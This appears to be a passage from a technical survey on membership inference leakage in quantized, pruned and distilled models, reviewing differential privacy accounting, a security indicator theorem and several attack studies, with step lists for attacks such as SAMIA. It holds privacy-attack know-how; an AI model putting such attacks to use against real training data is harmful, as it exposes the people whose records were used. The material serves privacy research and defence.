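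Compression can add leakage when it is calibrated on private records. Suppose an engineer sets a layer's activation range to the largest value that any calibration record produces, and stores that range in the model file. The original weights did not contain this number. An attacker with a candidate record can run it through the model and compare its largest activation with the stored range. A close match is evidence that the record was in the calibration set. AdaRound's rounding choices might also carry traces of the calibration records.

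QAT and fine-tuning after pruning use the training data far more, which could increase leakage. But a smaller or coarser network might fit particular records less closely, which would counteract the effect of the extra training. Theory alone does not settle which effect is larger.

Whether the white-box argument still holds depends on whose data the engineer uses for calibration. It holds for the private records if the calibration set is public text unrelated to them.

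### The matching rule for differential privacy

The same dividing line applies to differential privacy (DP). Suppose the training method T satisfies DP with parameters ε and δ, and let S be any set of compressed models. The compressed model is in S exactly when the original is one that Q maps into S. The DP bound holds for every set of original models, including the set that Q maps into S, so the compressed model satisfies DP with the same ε and δ.

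Steps that use private data again need their own protection, and each one adds to the total privacy loss. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, gives the basic rule that when several DP steps use the same data, their ε values add up and so do their δ values. If training has ε = 2 and fine-tuning after pruning has ε = 1, the total is ε = 3. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the limit on the share of members that any attack can identify then rises from 0.74% to 2.0%, plus δ. More careful accounting can give a smaller total.

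An engineer can avoid adding the ε values together by using separate records for each step. The overall ε is then the largest of the individual values, which is 2 in this example. The calibration or fine-tuning step still needs noise to protect the records it uses.

| Compression step after DP training | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|
| Rounding weights, or deleting the smallest | None |
| Calibrating or fine-tuning on public data | None for the private records |
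| Calibrating or fine-tuning on the same private records | Needs DP, and its cost adds to the total |
| Distilling on public data | None for the teacher's records |
| Distilling on the same private records | The student needs DP training too, and its cost adds to the total |

*Differentially Private Model Compression* (Mireshghallah, Backurs and colleagues, 2022) explains that training only the student with DP-SGD is not enough to make distillation differentially private, because the teacher's answers depend on the whole private data set. DP-SGD limits each record's direct contribution to the student's training, but not its influence through the teacher. The paper's solution is to train both networks with DP and divide the privacy budget between them.

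The guarantee sets only an upper bound on leakage, so rounding might reduce the actual leakage while leaving ε unchanged. How well DP-trained models withstand compression in practice is a separate, experimental question.

### A theorem about quantized models

Aubinais, Formont and colleagues (2026), in *An Indicator of Membership Inference Security in Post-Training Quantized Models*, tried to predict which quantization methods leak least without running attacks. They start from a measure called membership inference security (MIS). For an equal mix of members and non-members,

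MIS = 2 × (1 − accuracy of the best possible attack)

MIS ranges from 0, when the best possible attack is always right, to 1, when it is no better than guessing. An accuracy of 75% gives 0.5. The attacks considered include white-box attacks that nobody has invented yet. The quantity 1 − MIS is the distance between the probability distribution of a model paired with one of its own training records and that of a model paired with a fresh record.

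Computing MIS directly is impractical for large models, so Aubinais and colleagues looked for a substitute. They started from the fact that a quantized network has a finite number of possible weight settings. A network of d one-bit weights, for example, has 2ᵈ. They rank the settings by expected loss, the average loss over the whole population and not just the training set. If the best setting is far better than the rest, almost any training set will lead to it, so the finished model reveals almost nothing about individual records. If another setting is nearly as good, a few records can determine which of the two training selects, and the finished model then carries information about those records.

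The indicator r measures how decisively setting 1 wins:

r = ½ × the smallest value, over every other setting k, of (gap in expected loss)² / (variance of the loss difference)

The gap is the expected loss of setting k minus that of setting 1. The variance describes how much the difference between their losses varies across records. A larger r suggests more security.

If there is only one competitor, with a gap of 0.1 and a variance of 0.25, then r = ½ × 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.02. Doubling the gap to 0.2 quadruples r to 0.08. With 100 training records, the average loss difference has a standard deviation of √(0.25/100) = 0.05. A gap of 0.1 is two standard deviations, so the worse setting looks better by chance in about 2.3% of training sets. A gap of 0.2 is four standard deviations, so this happens in about 0.003% of training sets.

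The proof shows that 1 − MIS is at most twice the probability that training picks any setting other than setting 1. In the first case, this bound is about 0.046, so no attack could be right more than about 52.3% of the time.

The main theorem concerns what happens as the number of training records, n, grows and the network or quantization method changes with it. It makes four assumptions:

- The gap between the best and second-best settings shrinks towards zero, but more slowly than 1/√n.
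- The relative sizes of the gaps and variances settle down, only a finite number of competitors matter in the limit, and none of their loss differences is redundant.
- Extremely large loss differences are rare enough, which is true if the loss has an upper limit.
- The loss differences, after scaling, do not spread out without limit as n grows.

Under these conditions, 1 − MIS shrinks at least about as fast as e^(−nr), so security approaches its maximum. *Membership Inference Risks in Quantized Models*, a February 2025 version, also has a simpler theorem showing that 1 − MIS falls at least exponentially with the number of records when the network and quantization method stay fixed. Aubinais and colleagues caution that this theorem may be a poor guide for very large data sets, because developers usually build bigger networks when they have more data.

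### What the theorem leaves open

Aubinais and colleagues prove an upper limit on leakage, which is weaker than their claim that the distribution of losses fully characterizes MIS for large data sets. Comparing two upper limits does not establish which model leaks more. The theorem also describes only a trend as n grows without bound, so it does not establish how large n must be before the ranking becomes reliable.

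The proof also assumes that the quantized model has the lowest training loss of all the allowed settings. Ordinary post-training quantization (PTQ) does not guarantee this, because the allowed setting nearest to the trained weights may not have the lowest loss. Even AdaRound and similar methods don't examine every setting.

MIS also averages over people, so it can hide a few badly exposed records. If the best attack were 50.5% accurate, MIS would be 0.99, which looks almost perfectly secure, yet such an attack can identify 20 of 1,000 members with certainty. The general definition lets researchers give more weight to finding members, but it is still an average and can hide the same records.

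### Estimating and testing the indicator

Nobody can check 2ᵈ settings for a network of realistic size. Aubinais and colleagues instead sample settings that training passes through:

1. Train a network, and quantize a copy of it after each pass through the data.
2. Measure every copy's loss on each record in a separate validation set.
3. Treat the copy with the lowest average loss as setting 1, and calculate r from the others.
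4. Repeat over several training runs and average the results.

The reasoning is that settings with low loss matter most and probably lie near the path of training. The experiments support this but don't prove it. Another setting with similarly low loss that training never visited would lower the true r, so the estimate can make a model look safer than it is.

In the first test, Aubinais and colleagues trained 300 one-layer networks, each on 128 artificial records of 128 numbers, and applied eight quantization methods, from 1 bit to 5 bits. They ranked the quantizers by r and, for comparison, by how well a separate network could tell members from non-members using the record, the quantized weights and the loss. The two rankings were similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means identical order. The ranking by r settled after about 15 training runs instead of 150, which cut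 the time from about ten hours to one.

The 4-bit and 5-bit versions were the least secure, and a 1.58-bit version that set 90% of the weights to zero was the most secure. Part of this order follows from the data-processing argument. Anyone can read the sign of each weight from the 5-bit version, so the 1-bit version, which keeps only the signs, can't help the best white-box attacker more than the 5-bit version does.

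In a second test, closer to practice, Aubinais and colleagues fine-tuned 20 copies of a language model with half a billion weights to describe molecules or generate them from descriptions, with about 10,000 examples per copy. They then quantized the copies with three common software packages. Versions with a higher r were harder to attack, including with an offline form of LiRA that used 35 reference models. Most of the simpler attacks did no better than guessing, so only the stronger ones, which compare the target with reference models, were a useful test of r. On two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, the rank correlation between r and the success of one of these attacks was −0.77 and −0.87. This is good evidence that r can rank quantizers, at least for models fine-tuned on this kind of data.

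The third test measured how quantization affected the performance of small networks that predict properties of molecules, such as whether a compound crosses from the blood into the brain. At 2 bits and above, quantization preserved performance on yes-or-no questions but did not improve security as measured by r. At 1.58 bits, r improved, but performance fell by about 10%. Predicting exact quantities was much harder. For the dose at which a compound becomes lethal, the full-precision networks explained about half the variation, the 4-bit versions explained a third, and the 3-bit versions did worse than always guessing the average.

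Aubinais and colleagues found no quantizer that combined strong performance with high security. Fu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from attack experiments, where quantizing to 4 to 8 bits largely preserved the risk of membership inference. This agreement is useful because the third test involved no attacks and relied on r alone.

### Equal accuracy does not imply equal security

A developer might hope that a compressed model with the same accuracy as the original also leaks the same amount. Li and colleagues, at the University of South Florida and Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, argue against this assumption. They use the term "security drift" for the change in a security property S when compression turns a model f into f′:

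ΔS = |S(f) − S(f′)|

S could be resistance to misuse, privacy leakage or something else. They argue that nearly equal task performance does not imply that ΔS is near zero, because compression methods aim only to preserve performance. A developer also needs to know whether leakage rose or fell, but the absolute value in the formula removes that information.

A compressed model can perform as well as the original on new data and still leak more about which records were used in training. Imagine a compressed model that behaves exactly like the original, except that it reports 100% confidence in the correct label for every training record. Its accuracy on new data is unchanged, but an attacker can now easily identify the training records. This example does not show whether any real compression method has this effect, or how often.

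Li and colleagues measured refusals of harmful requests, so their experiments do not fill that gap. They gave six language models 100 such requests before and after compression. In 5% to 22% of cases, depending on the model, quantizing to 4 bits changed whether the model refused. They did not report task accuracy for the same models, so the results don't directly compare equally accurate versions, even for refusals.

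Li and colleagues name privacy leakage as a possible form of drift but did not test for it with membership inference or extraction. They also suggest that small add-on weight tables may make membership inference easier, because these tables concentrate what a model learned from its fine-tuning data. Developers, including Apple, sometimes use such tables to repair compressed models, so the suggestion is worth testing directly.

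## Membership attacks on quantized classifiers

Storing a classifier's weights in 8 bits leaves membership inference about as successful as before, and 4 bits usually reduces it only a little. These results are consistent across the larger experiments. Below 4 bits, attacks often find far fewer members, but the network still works in some experiments and not in others. Some of these experiments may overstate the fall in leakage, because the attacker's shadow models did not match the quantized target or the published description leaves unclear whether they did.

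### Early tests

In *Towards Model Quantization on the Resilience Against Membership Inference Attacks* (2022), Kowalski, Famili and Lao ran what they describe as the first test of how quantization affects membership inference. They trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, on half of CIFAR-10, along with three versions quantized using DoReFa-Net, a quantization-aware training (QAT) method. Their attack used no shadow models and labelled an image a member if the network's highest class probability exceeded a threshold. At the best threshold, its accuracy was more than 68% on the full-precision network and about 63% on the heavily quantized ones.

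Rounding probably did not cause this drop. All the networks labelled nearly 100% of their training images correctly, but the full-precision network scored only 75.7% on new images, against about 85% for the quantized ones. It was therefore the most overfitted of the four. Kowalski and colleagues also ran a baseline called the gap attack, which labels an image a member whenever the network classifies it correctly. Its accuracy is

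½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

With a training accuracy of 100%, this gives 62.2% for the full-precision network and 57.4% for the 4-bit one. The measured values were 62.2% and 57.3%, so the difference in test accuracy explains nearly all of the drop in this attack's success.

Rounding to 16 bits leaves 65,536 allowed values and barely changes a weight, yet the gap attack's accuracy on the 16-bit network fell to 57.5%, almost as far as at 4 bits. DoReFa-Net also passes every weight through a squashing function before rounding it, whatever the bit width, and this change to training may have reduced overfitting by itself.

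Famili and Lao (2023), in *Deep Neural Network Quantization Framework for Effective Defense against Membership Inference Attacks*, designed a quantizer to resist these attacks and tested it with a shadow model. On a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, attack accuracy fell from 67.5% at full precision to 53.6% with 4-bit weights. The share of members identified fell from nearly 100% to 26%, but this overstates the improvement because the false positive rate also fell, from 65% to 18%, so the two shares are not comparable. Both false positive rates are far above the 0.1% that matters for confident identification. Carlini and colleagues found that at low false positive rates, this older style of shadow-model attack does not perform much better than checking the loss.

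A more serious problem is that Famili and Lao quantized the target but left the shadow model at full precision. They report that the shadow model failed to learn the quantized network's behavior. The attack therefore learned to recognize members from a network unlike its target, which a real attacker could avoid by quantizing the shadow model too. Bit width also had no consistent effect on their larger network, ResNet-50, where attack accuracy was 57.7% at 4 bits, 59.4% at 8 and 56.9% at 16.

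These tests show that some quantized networks resist some weak attacks. They do not show that quantization was the reason.

### Rounding only the weights

Zhang and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg and Nanjing University published a much stricter test in December 2025. They used LiRA with 64 shadow models and measured the true positive rate (TPR) at a 0.1% false positive rate (FPR). Their main network was ResNet-18, trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which has slightly larger images in 200 classes. They then quantized the weights to 4, 2 and 1.58 bits with three post-training quantization (PTQ) methods (AdaRound, BRECQ and OBC) and left activations at full precision.

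At 4 bits, accuracy and leakage both stayed close to their full-precision levels. On CIFAR-10, the membership attack had a true positive rate of 7.90% against the 4-bit AdaRound network and 7.76% against the full-precision network, a difference too small to mean much.

Lower bit widths had a large effect. On CIFAR-100, AdaRound gave these results:

| Weights | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Members identified, out of 25,000 |
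|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 37.65% | about 9,400 |
| 2-bit | 21.96% | about 5,500 |
| 1.58-bit | 0.31% | about 80 |

Even the last figure is three times what guessing would achieve. The tradeoff was a fall in test accuracy from 70.2% to 62.4%. At 1.58 bits, test accuracy was 64.3% with OBC and 67.6% with BRECQ. At one bit per weight, it fell to about 1% with all three methods, the same as guessing among 100 classes.

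The network trained on TinyImageNet was harder to compress. At full precision it leaked more, with an attack true-positive rate (TPR) of 53.04%, and classified 58% of new images correctly. Quantizing it to 2 bits with AdaRound cut the TPR to 9.83% but lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points. At 1.58 bits, accuracy was 33%, about 26 points below full precision.

Zhang and colleagues recovered much of this accuracy by storing the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores, in 8 bits. AdaRound's loss of accuracy shrank to 1.9 points at 2 bits and 5.6 points at 1.58 bits. The 8-bit layer adds little to the network's size, because it holds only about 100,000 of the 11 million weights. Leakage rose as accuracy recovered, but the 1.58-bit networks with an 8-bit last layer were still both more accurate and less leaky than 2-bit networks without one. Two networks of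 nearly the same size can therefore leak different amounts, depending on which layers are stored in more bits.

Leakage can also vary between runs of the same method. Zhang and colleagues repeated the 1.58-bit experiment 100 times. On CIFAR-100, the AdaRound and OBC networks gave similar results each time, but the BRECQ networks split into two clusters, one with distinctly higher leakage and higher accuracy. BRECQ also produced the lowest leakage of any method in some runs. An average over these runs describes neither cluster, and a developer ships only one network, so testing that network is safer than relying on a published figure for BRECQ.

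Jebreel and colleagues found that the records LiRA flags at extremely low false positive rates change considerably from run to run, although its ranking of records is more stable. The attack may therefore expose different people in two quantized networks even when its true positive rate is the same on both.

### Whether the shadow models matched the target

Zhang and colleagues describe quantizing the target network and then attacking it, but they do not say whether they also quantized the 64 shadow models. If they did not, LiRA compared the quantized target's confidence with that of full-precision models.

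Consider again the unusual picture whose LiRA curves centre on 6 for models trained with it and 2 for models trained without it, each with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 5 favours membership by 55 to 1. Suppose quantization lowers every network's score on this picture by 2, so that the target now gives 3:

| Shadow models | Centres of the two curves | Odds at a score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 6 and 2 | 55 to 1 against membership |
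| Quantized like the target | 4 and 0 | 55 to 1 for membership |

The unusual picture is as exposed as before, but the mismatched attack misses it. Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because an easy picture, for which the two curves coincide, keeps a ratio of 1 and now ranks above the unusual one. A mismatch can reduce the attack's success most on the records that were easiest to identify.

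Such an error would be small at 4 bits, where rounding hardly changes the outputs, and largest at 1.58 bits. Unmatched shadow models could therefore produce part of the pattern Zhang and colleagues found, even if leakage itself fell less than measured.

Evidence on the likely size of the error is indirect. *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023) tested LiRA with shadow models whose architecture differed from the target's. Differences within one family of networks usually weakened the attack very little, but larger differences could weaken it significantly. It is unclear which case a 1.58-bit copy of the same architecture resembles. Some of the fall is probably real, because Aubinais and colleagues' indicator r, which uses no shadow models, also points to less leakage from 1.58-bit networks.

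The measured leakage depended on the attack. On TinyImageNet at 2 bits, Zhang and colleagues found almost no members with the offline version of LiRA, but about 10% to 13% with the online version. If they had run only the offline attack, 2-bit quantization would have looked like nearly complete protection even though the networks were leaking.

### Rounding weights and activations

Fu and colleagues, at Stevens Institute of Technology, tested a wider range of methods in October 2026. They ran eight attacks against six quantization methods, and rounded weights and activations to the same number of bits. Their networks were:

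- ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-100.
- MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, trained on CINIC-10, a ten-class image collection.
- Two five-layer networks trained on tables of records called Texas and Location.

Three of the quantization methods work after training: PQ, which is PyTorch's own quantizer, AdaRound, and QDrop, which leaves some activations unrounded at random while it chooses the weights. PACT, HAWQ and BSQ quantize during training, and the last two mix bit widths across layers. These are the results for RMIA, the strongest black-box attack in the study at low error rates, with attack accuracy first and TPR at 1% FPR second:

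| Version | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 87.1%, 51.8% | 77.8%, 7.8% |
| PQ, 4-bit | 82.5%, 42.6% | 53.4%, 4.4% |
| AdaRound, 4-bit | 82.6%, 44.3% | 59.2%, 5.4% |
| QDrop, 4-bit | 81.4%, 46.8% | 56.8%, 5.2% |
| HAWQ, 4-bit | 87.0%, 50.1% | 57.6%, 6.5% |
| PACT, 4-bit | 86.0%, 50.7% | 59.9%, 6.6% |
| BSQ, 4-bit | 70.2%, 18.4% | 65.8%, 5.3% |

For ResNet-18, five of the six methods left most of the leakage in place. BSQ is the exception, but it also adds a training penalty that pushes the network to use fewer bits. The penalty may have reduced memorization by itself, so the result is weak evidence about 4-bit rounding in general. At 8 bits, quantization had almost no effect on attacks against ResNet-18, which matches an earlier result that Fu and colleagues cite.

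Both studies tested AdaRound at 4 bits, with slightly different results. Zhang and colleagues saw essentially no change in leakage, whereas Fu and colleagues saw the TPR fall from 51.8% to 44.3%. Rounding the activations may explain the difference, but the attacks and error rates also differed. Fu and colleagues do not describe quantizing their shadow models either, and leave designing attacks adapted to quantized networks to future work.

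Attacks worked considerably better with access to the model's internal values. One white-box attack combined the probability of the correct label with the size of the gradient in the last layer, which measures how much training on the record would still change that layer. It identified 82.4% of ResNet-18's members at 1% FPR, compared with RMIA's 51.8%. At 4 bits it still identified 69% to 81%, except with BSQ, where it identified 35%. These results seem to conflict with the view that white-box access adds little to membership inference. Fu and colleagues did not run LiRA, so a stronger black-box attack might close some of the gap. If it doesn't, a phone's owner can learn considerably more about the training data from a quantized model file than from the model's answers alone.

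### What attack accuracy hides

Fu and colleagues single out MobileNetV2 as the case where 4-bit quantization greatly weakened attacks. Attack accuracy supports this, since attacks on most of the quantized versions came close to the 50% accuracy of guessing. With PACT, however, RMIA's TPR at 1% FPR fell by only about a sixth, from 7.8% to 6.6%, while its advantage over guessing fell by nearly two thirds, from 27.8 points to 9.9. Quantization made the typical member much harder to identify but protected the most exposed members far less.

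The opposite happened on the Location records. PQ left RMIA's accuracy almost unchanged, at 74.4% compared with 74.3%, but the TPR fell from 17.5% to 12.0%. Fu and colleagues describe the trends in the two measures as similar, but these cases contradict that description.

The C-MIA attack trains a classifier on the probability that shadow models assign to the correct label. Against the full-precision ResNet-18, it was right 85.2% of the time, but at a 1% false positive rate it found only 0.74% of members, fewer than the 1% that random guessing would find.

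### Why MobileNetV2 changed more than ResNet-18

Fu and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two networks to their outputs. They compared how uncertain each network's predictions were on members and on non-members, before and after 4-bit quantization. The two distributions stayed well apart on ResNet-18 but moved closer together on MobileNetV2, which left attacks with less to exploit. They conclude that changes in output distributions fully explain the effect of quantization on privacy, that changes in overfitting explain it only partly, and that changes in the network's accuracy do not explain it.

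That conclusion is too strong for the evidence, which comes from two settings that differ in both the network and the data. It is also close to true by definition, because a black-box attack uses only the model's outputs and must weaken if the outputs for members and non-members become similar. The comparison does not show why rounding had this effect on one network and not the other.

The two settings also do not rule out the simpler explanations. At 4 bits, most methods reduced MobileNetV2's accuracy much more than ResNet-18's, and MobileNetV2's overfitting also fell much further. BSQ was the exception on model accuracy, and it also left MobileNetV2 most vulnerable to RMIA, as measured by attack accuracy. One would expect these results if attacks weakened because the network itself got worse.

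This is harder to judge because Fu and colleagues measured usefulness by the share of *training* images that the network classifies correctly. If that share fell from 99% to 80%, accuracy on new images could have fallen by a little or a lot. If accuracy on new images fell only from 60% to 59%, the network has mostly forgotten individual training images, which is good for privacy and barely affects users. If it fell from 60% to 45%, the network has become less useful.

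The design of MobileNetV2 offers a more mechanical explanation. It saves computation by using depthwise filters, each of which processes a single channel. A 3 × 3 depthwise filter has only nine weights, so its rounding errors are less likely to average out. *Why Sub-4-Bit Vision CNNs Collapse and Where Mixed-Precision Recovery Stops* (2026) reports that the accuracy of EfficientNet-B0, another compact network, fell from 72.9% to 0.3% when every layer had 3-bit weights. Besides the small filters, it attributes the drop to individual large weights, which stretch the rounding step until most other weights become zero, and to normalization layers, which keep using averages measured before rounding.

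Rounding activations as well as weights lowered MobileNetV2's accuracy by about 11 more points and ResNet-18's by about one. *FlexRound* (2023) reports these results for AdaRound on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With 4-bit weights alone, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 67.8% for MobileNetV2 and from 69.8% to 69.2% for ResNet-18. With 4-bit activations as well, under slightly different settings, it fell to 56.7% for MobileNetV2 and 68.2% for ResNet-18.

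The drop in leakage for the 4-bit MobileNetV2 may therefore be due more to that network's poor tolerance for rounding than to any privacy benefit of quantization. A better quantizer that restored its accuracy might also restore some of the leakage.

### Why 2 bits ruined one network and spared another

The two main studies, which both trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, disagree most at 2 bits. Quantizing the weights with BRECQ lowered test accuracy by only 0.4 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, QDrop and HAWQ reduced training accuracy to about 1%, which is chance level for 100 classes. MobileNetV2 fell to about 10%, chance level for ten classes. Most attacks on 2-bit networks did little better than chance, but classifiers this inaccurate would not be deployed.

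The different measures of accuracy cannot explain this, because a network normally does at least as well on its training images as on new ones. Using training accuracy should therefore have made Fu and colleagues' networks look better.

Activations are the most likely explanation for the difference, since only Fu and colleagues rounded them. Other experiments confirm that rounding activations can severely reduce accuracy. *Channel-Wise and Token-Aware Post-Training Quantization for Visual State Space Duality* (2026), which studied a different kind of image network, found that 4-bit weights lowered accuracy by 0.7 points and 4-bit activations lowered it by 81.3 points, using a simple method for setting the range. *PTQ-NAS-Bench* (2026) quantized many small networks and found that 2-bit activations failed in all of them. With 2-bit weights, some networks lost very little accuracy and others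 collapsed.

However, rounding activations to 2 bits need not destroy ResNet-18. *QDrop* (2022), the paper that introduced the method, reports 51.1% accuracy on ImageNet with weights and activations both at 2 bits, on a task with ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100. *PD-Quant* (2022) ran the same method again at several combinations of bit widths:

| Weights | Activations | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 |
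|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | Full precision | 71.0% | 72.6% |
| 2-bit | 4-bit | 64.6% | 53.4% |
| 4-bit | 2-bit | 57.6% | 17.3% |
| 2-bit | 2-bit | 51.4% | 10.3% |

At 2 bits, quantizing activations did more damage than quantizing weights, especially in MobileNetV2. But the result in the last row for ResNet-18 is far from the 1% that Fu and colleagues found with a method of the same name, so another factor must have contributed.

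One candidate is the treatment of the first and last layers. Both *QDrop* and *PD-Quant* kept them at 8 bits in these tests. Fu and colleagues say they used the same bit width for weights and activations, and mention no exception for these layers. This could matter a lot, because in a side experiment in *PD-Quant*, rounding only the first layer's weights to 2 bits, with one step size for the whole layer, cut ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy from 71% to 11%.

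The rounding method matters too. Another *PD-Quant* test kept activations at full precision and tuned only the step sizes of the 2-bit weights, not whether each weight was rounded up or down. ResNet-18's accuracy fell to about 0.1%. So 2-bit weights can ruin a network even when activations are untouched, but AdaRound, BRECQ and QDrop avoid this by choosing the rounding carefully. Zhang and colleagues also used a separate step size for each channel, which generally loses less detail than the single step size per layer that Fu and colleagues used for PQ.

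PACT, which learns its numerical ranges during training, was the only method in Fu and colleagues' tests whose 2-bit network was still clearly more accurate on its training images than on test images. This suggests that 2-bit storage does not by itself remove the traces of training records.

No published test yet separates these causes. A suitable test would keep the network and data fixed, vary the bit widths of weights and activations separately, and quantize the shadow models the same way as the target. Until then, Zhang and colleagues' results are the better guide to 2-bit weights in a working network, though their attack may have been mismatched. Fu and colleagues' 2-bit results mostly describe networks that had stopped working.

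### Calibration images

One result in *PD-Quant* suggests that quantization can create a membership signal as well as weaken one. The software quantized ResNet-18's weights and activations to 2 bits, using 1,024 calibration images drawn from the ImageNet training set. It adjusted the rounding to keep the network's final predictions close to the original ones:

| Version | Accuracy on calibration images | Accuracy on new images |
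|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 70.9% | 71.0% |
| 2-bit, matching predictions only | 70.5% | 1.1% |
| 2-bit, with added safeguards | 68.3% | 52.7% |

The full-precision network did no better on the calibration images than on new ones, so the gap attack would have done no better than chance against it. Against the first 2-bit version, the attack would tell calibration images from new ones with about 85% accuracy. The safeguards, which keep the network's intermediate values close to the originals and randomly leave some activations unrounded, reduce this to about 58%.

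*PD-Quant* reports accuracy but no membership attacks. The first 2-bit version is useless in practice, but the second is usable, and a stronger attack than the gap attack might find more leakage. The people at risk would be the few whose records the engineer used for calibration.

Zhang and colleagues also calibrated on 1,024 training images, about 4% of the 25,000 members in their CIFAR-100 experiment, but did not report leakage for those images separately. With AdaRound at 1.58 bits, LiRA identified only about 80 members in all, so it must have missed most of the calibration images. At higher bit widths, an average over all members could hide a difference between the calibration images and the rest.

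An engineer can avoid this risk by calibrating on public images, provided those images are similar enough to the private ones. *QDrop* tested this on an ImageNet classifier with 4-bit weights and activations. Accuracy was 68.9% after calibration on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and 52.9% after calibration on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-100.

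## Membership attacks on pruned classifiers

Pruning a classifier and then fine-tuning it on the original training records usually makes membership inference easier. The evidence for the direction of this effect is fairly good, but its size is poorly known because the largest study used a stronger attack on the pruned networks than on the originals, and newer studies did not run the same attack on both. One early experiment found instead that pruning protects training data.

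### An early claim that pruning protects

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Against Membership Inference Attack*, proposed pruning as a defence. Their algorithm tries a range of sparsity settings. At each setting it trains the classifier, removes weights and trains an attack, and it then keeps the setting at which the attack gains least. The attack is a neural network that sees a record, its label and the classifier's output probabilities. These are some of the results:

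| Network and data | Test accuracy, original → pruned | Attack accuracy, original → pruned |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 99.3% → 99.4% | 67.0% → 53.4% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 64.8% → 66.9% | 67.6% → 58.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 73.5% → 74.1% | 69.9% → 63.5% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.8% → 69.3% | 66.2% → 61.3% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 64.1% → 57.7% | 66.2% → 62.7% |

The largest reduction, given in the abstract as 13.6%, is 13.6 percentage points. It comes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the attack's starting accuracy of 67% is hard to explain. The original network classified 99.3% of new digits correctly, so the gap attack could not have scored above 50.4%. An attack that uses confidence can do better, but 67% is high for a network that overfits so little. The same attack scored 78.5% on a LeNet-5 trained with differential privacy, which should have been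 harder to attack. Something other than leakage may have raised these scores. For example, an uneven mix of members and non-members would let an attacker score above 50% by always guessing the more common group.

The results for VGG16 and ResNet-18 are more believable, with reductions of 3 to 9 points and little or no loss of accuracy. But the algorithm chose each sparsity level because an attack performed poorly at that level, so a similar attack is a weak test of the result.

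Wang and colleagues also give a formula for the best possible attacker's gain:

gain = −log 4 + 2 × JS

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) measures how much the classifier's outputs on members differ from its outputs on non-members. When JS is zero, the attacker can only guess. Wang and colleagues expect pruning to lower JS because it can reduce overfitting, but they offer this as an intuition. The formula does not show it, and their theorem about pruned networks concerns accuracy rather than privacy.

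### Deleting weights and retraining have opposite effects

Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar (2020), in *Towards Privacy Aware Deep Learning for Embedded Systems*, examined the two steps of pruning separately. They used a single attack, which labels a record a member if the network's highest class probability exceeds a threshold. Deleting the weights closest to zero lowered both the attack's success and the network's test accuracy. Retraining the network to recover accuracy then raised leakage above that of the unpruned network.

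This fits the data-processing argument, which covers deletion but not retraining on the original records. Deletion alone reduced leakage, but this is of limited use because the network also became less accurate.

### The confidence and sensitivity gaps

Yuan and Zhang expected fine-tuning to make a pruned network behave more differently on members and non-members, and they defined two measures of the difference. The confidence gap is

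average probability of the correct label for members − the same average for non-members

If a network gives the correct label an average probability of 99% for members and 90% for non-members, the gap is 9 percentage points. If the non-member average falls to 84% after pruning and fine-tuning, the gap widens to 15 points.

The second measure concerns how much a prediction moves when the input changes slightly. For a record x, the sensitivity is

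(1/n) × the sum over n trials of |f(x + s × noise) − f(x)| / s

where f(x) is the network's probability for the correct label, the noise is random and s sets its size. If noise of size 0.01 moves the probability from 0.84 to 0.82, that trial contributes 0.02 / 0.01 = 2. Yuan and Zhang used ten trials, so an attacker needs only 11 queries per record, which is no obstacle for someone who has the model on their own phone. The sensitivity gap is the average sensitivity of members minus that of non-members.

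Yuan and Zhang removed 70% of the weights from a DenseNet-121, a 121-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned it. Both gaps widened, by different amounts for different classes. If the network is highly confident about nearly all ships but, among cats, only about those it trained on, then 95% confidence gives an attacker good evidence that a cat was in the training data but weak evidence that a ship was.

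Their attack, called SAMIA, uses these differences as follows:

1. Train five shadow models on similar data, then prune and fine-tune them.
2. For each of the shadow models' members and non-members, collect the class probabilities, the sensitivities and the correct label.
3. Train an attack network on this information to recognize members. Its self-attention layers, which let each input affect how much weight the others receive, allow it to learn a different threshold for each class.
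4. Query the target network about a record and give the results to the attack network.

A simpler attack, Conf, also sets a separate threshold for each class, but it uses only the probability of the correct label. SAMIA's advantage over Conf must therefore come from the sensitivities, the other probabilities and how it combines them.

### Results from 255 pruned networks

Yuan and Zhang tested 255 pruned networks on seven data sets. Four contain images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, photographs of house numbers, and slides of colorectal tissue. The other three are tables of hospital stays (Texas), visited places (Location) and shopping records (Purchase). The architectures were ResNet-18, VGG16, DenseNet-121 and, for the tables, a small fully connected network. Sparsity ranged from 50% to 90%, and there were four ways to choose what to remove:

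- **L1 unstructured** removes the individual weights closest to zero.
- **L1 structured** removes the filters whose weights have the smallest absolute values.
- **L2 structured** does the same using the square root of the sum of squared weights.
- **Slimming** removes the channels with the smallest scaling factors, which the network learns during training.

Attacks were more accurate on most pruned networks than on the originals at similar test accuracy, and often even when the pruned network classified new records less accurately. L1 unstructured pruning and slimming leaked the most, while L1 structured pruning leaked the least, though sometimes still more than no pruning. Yuan and Zhang suggest that removing whole filters limits how closely the network can fit its training records during fine-tuning. Structured pruning is also the kind that speeds up a model on ordinary hardware, so its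 lower leakage may be more relevant to phones.

Attack accuracy always rose at low sparsity, where the networks kept their test accuracy, but sometimes fell at high sparsity, where they became worse at their task. More pruning therefore did not consistently increase leakage. Sparsity levels are not fully comparable across methods because those for structured pruning count only the convolution layers, which hold the filters.

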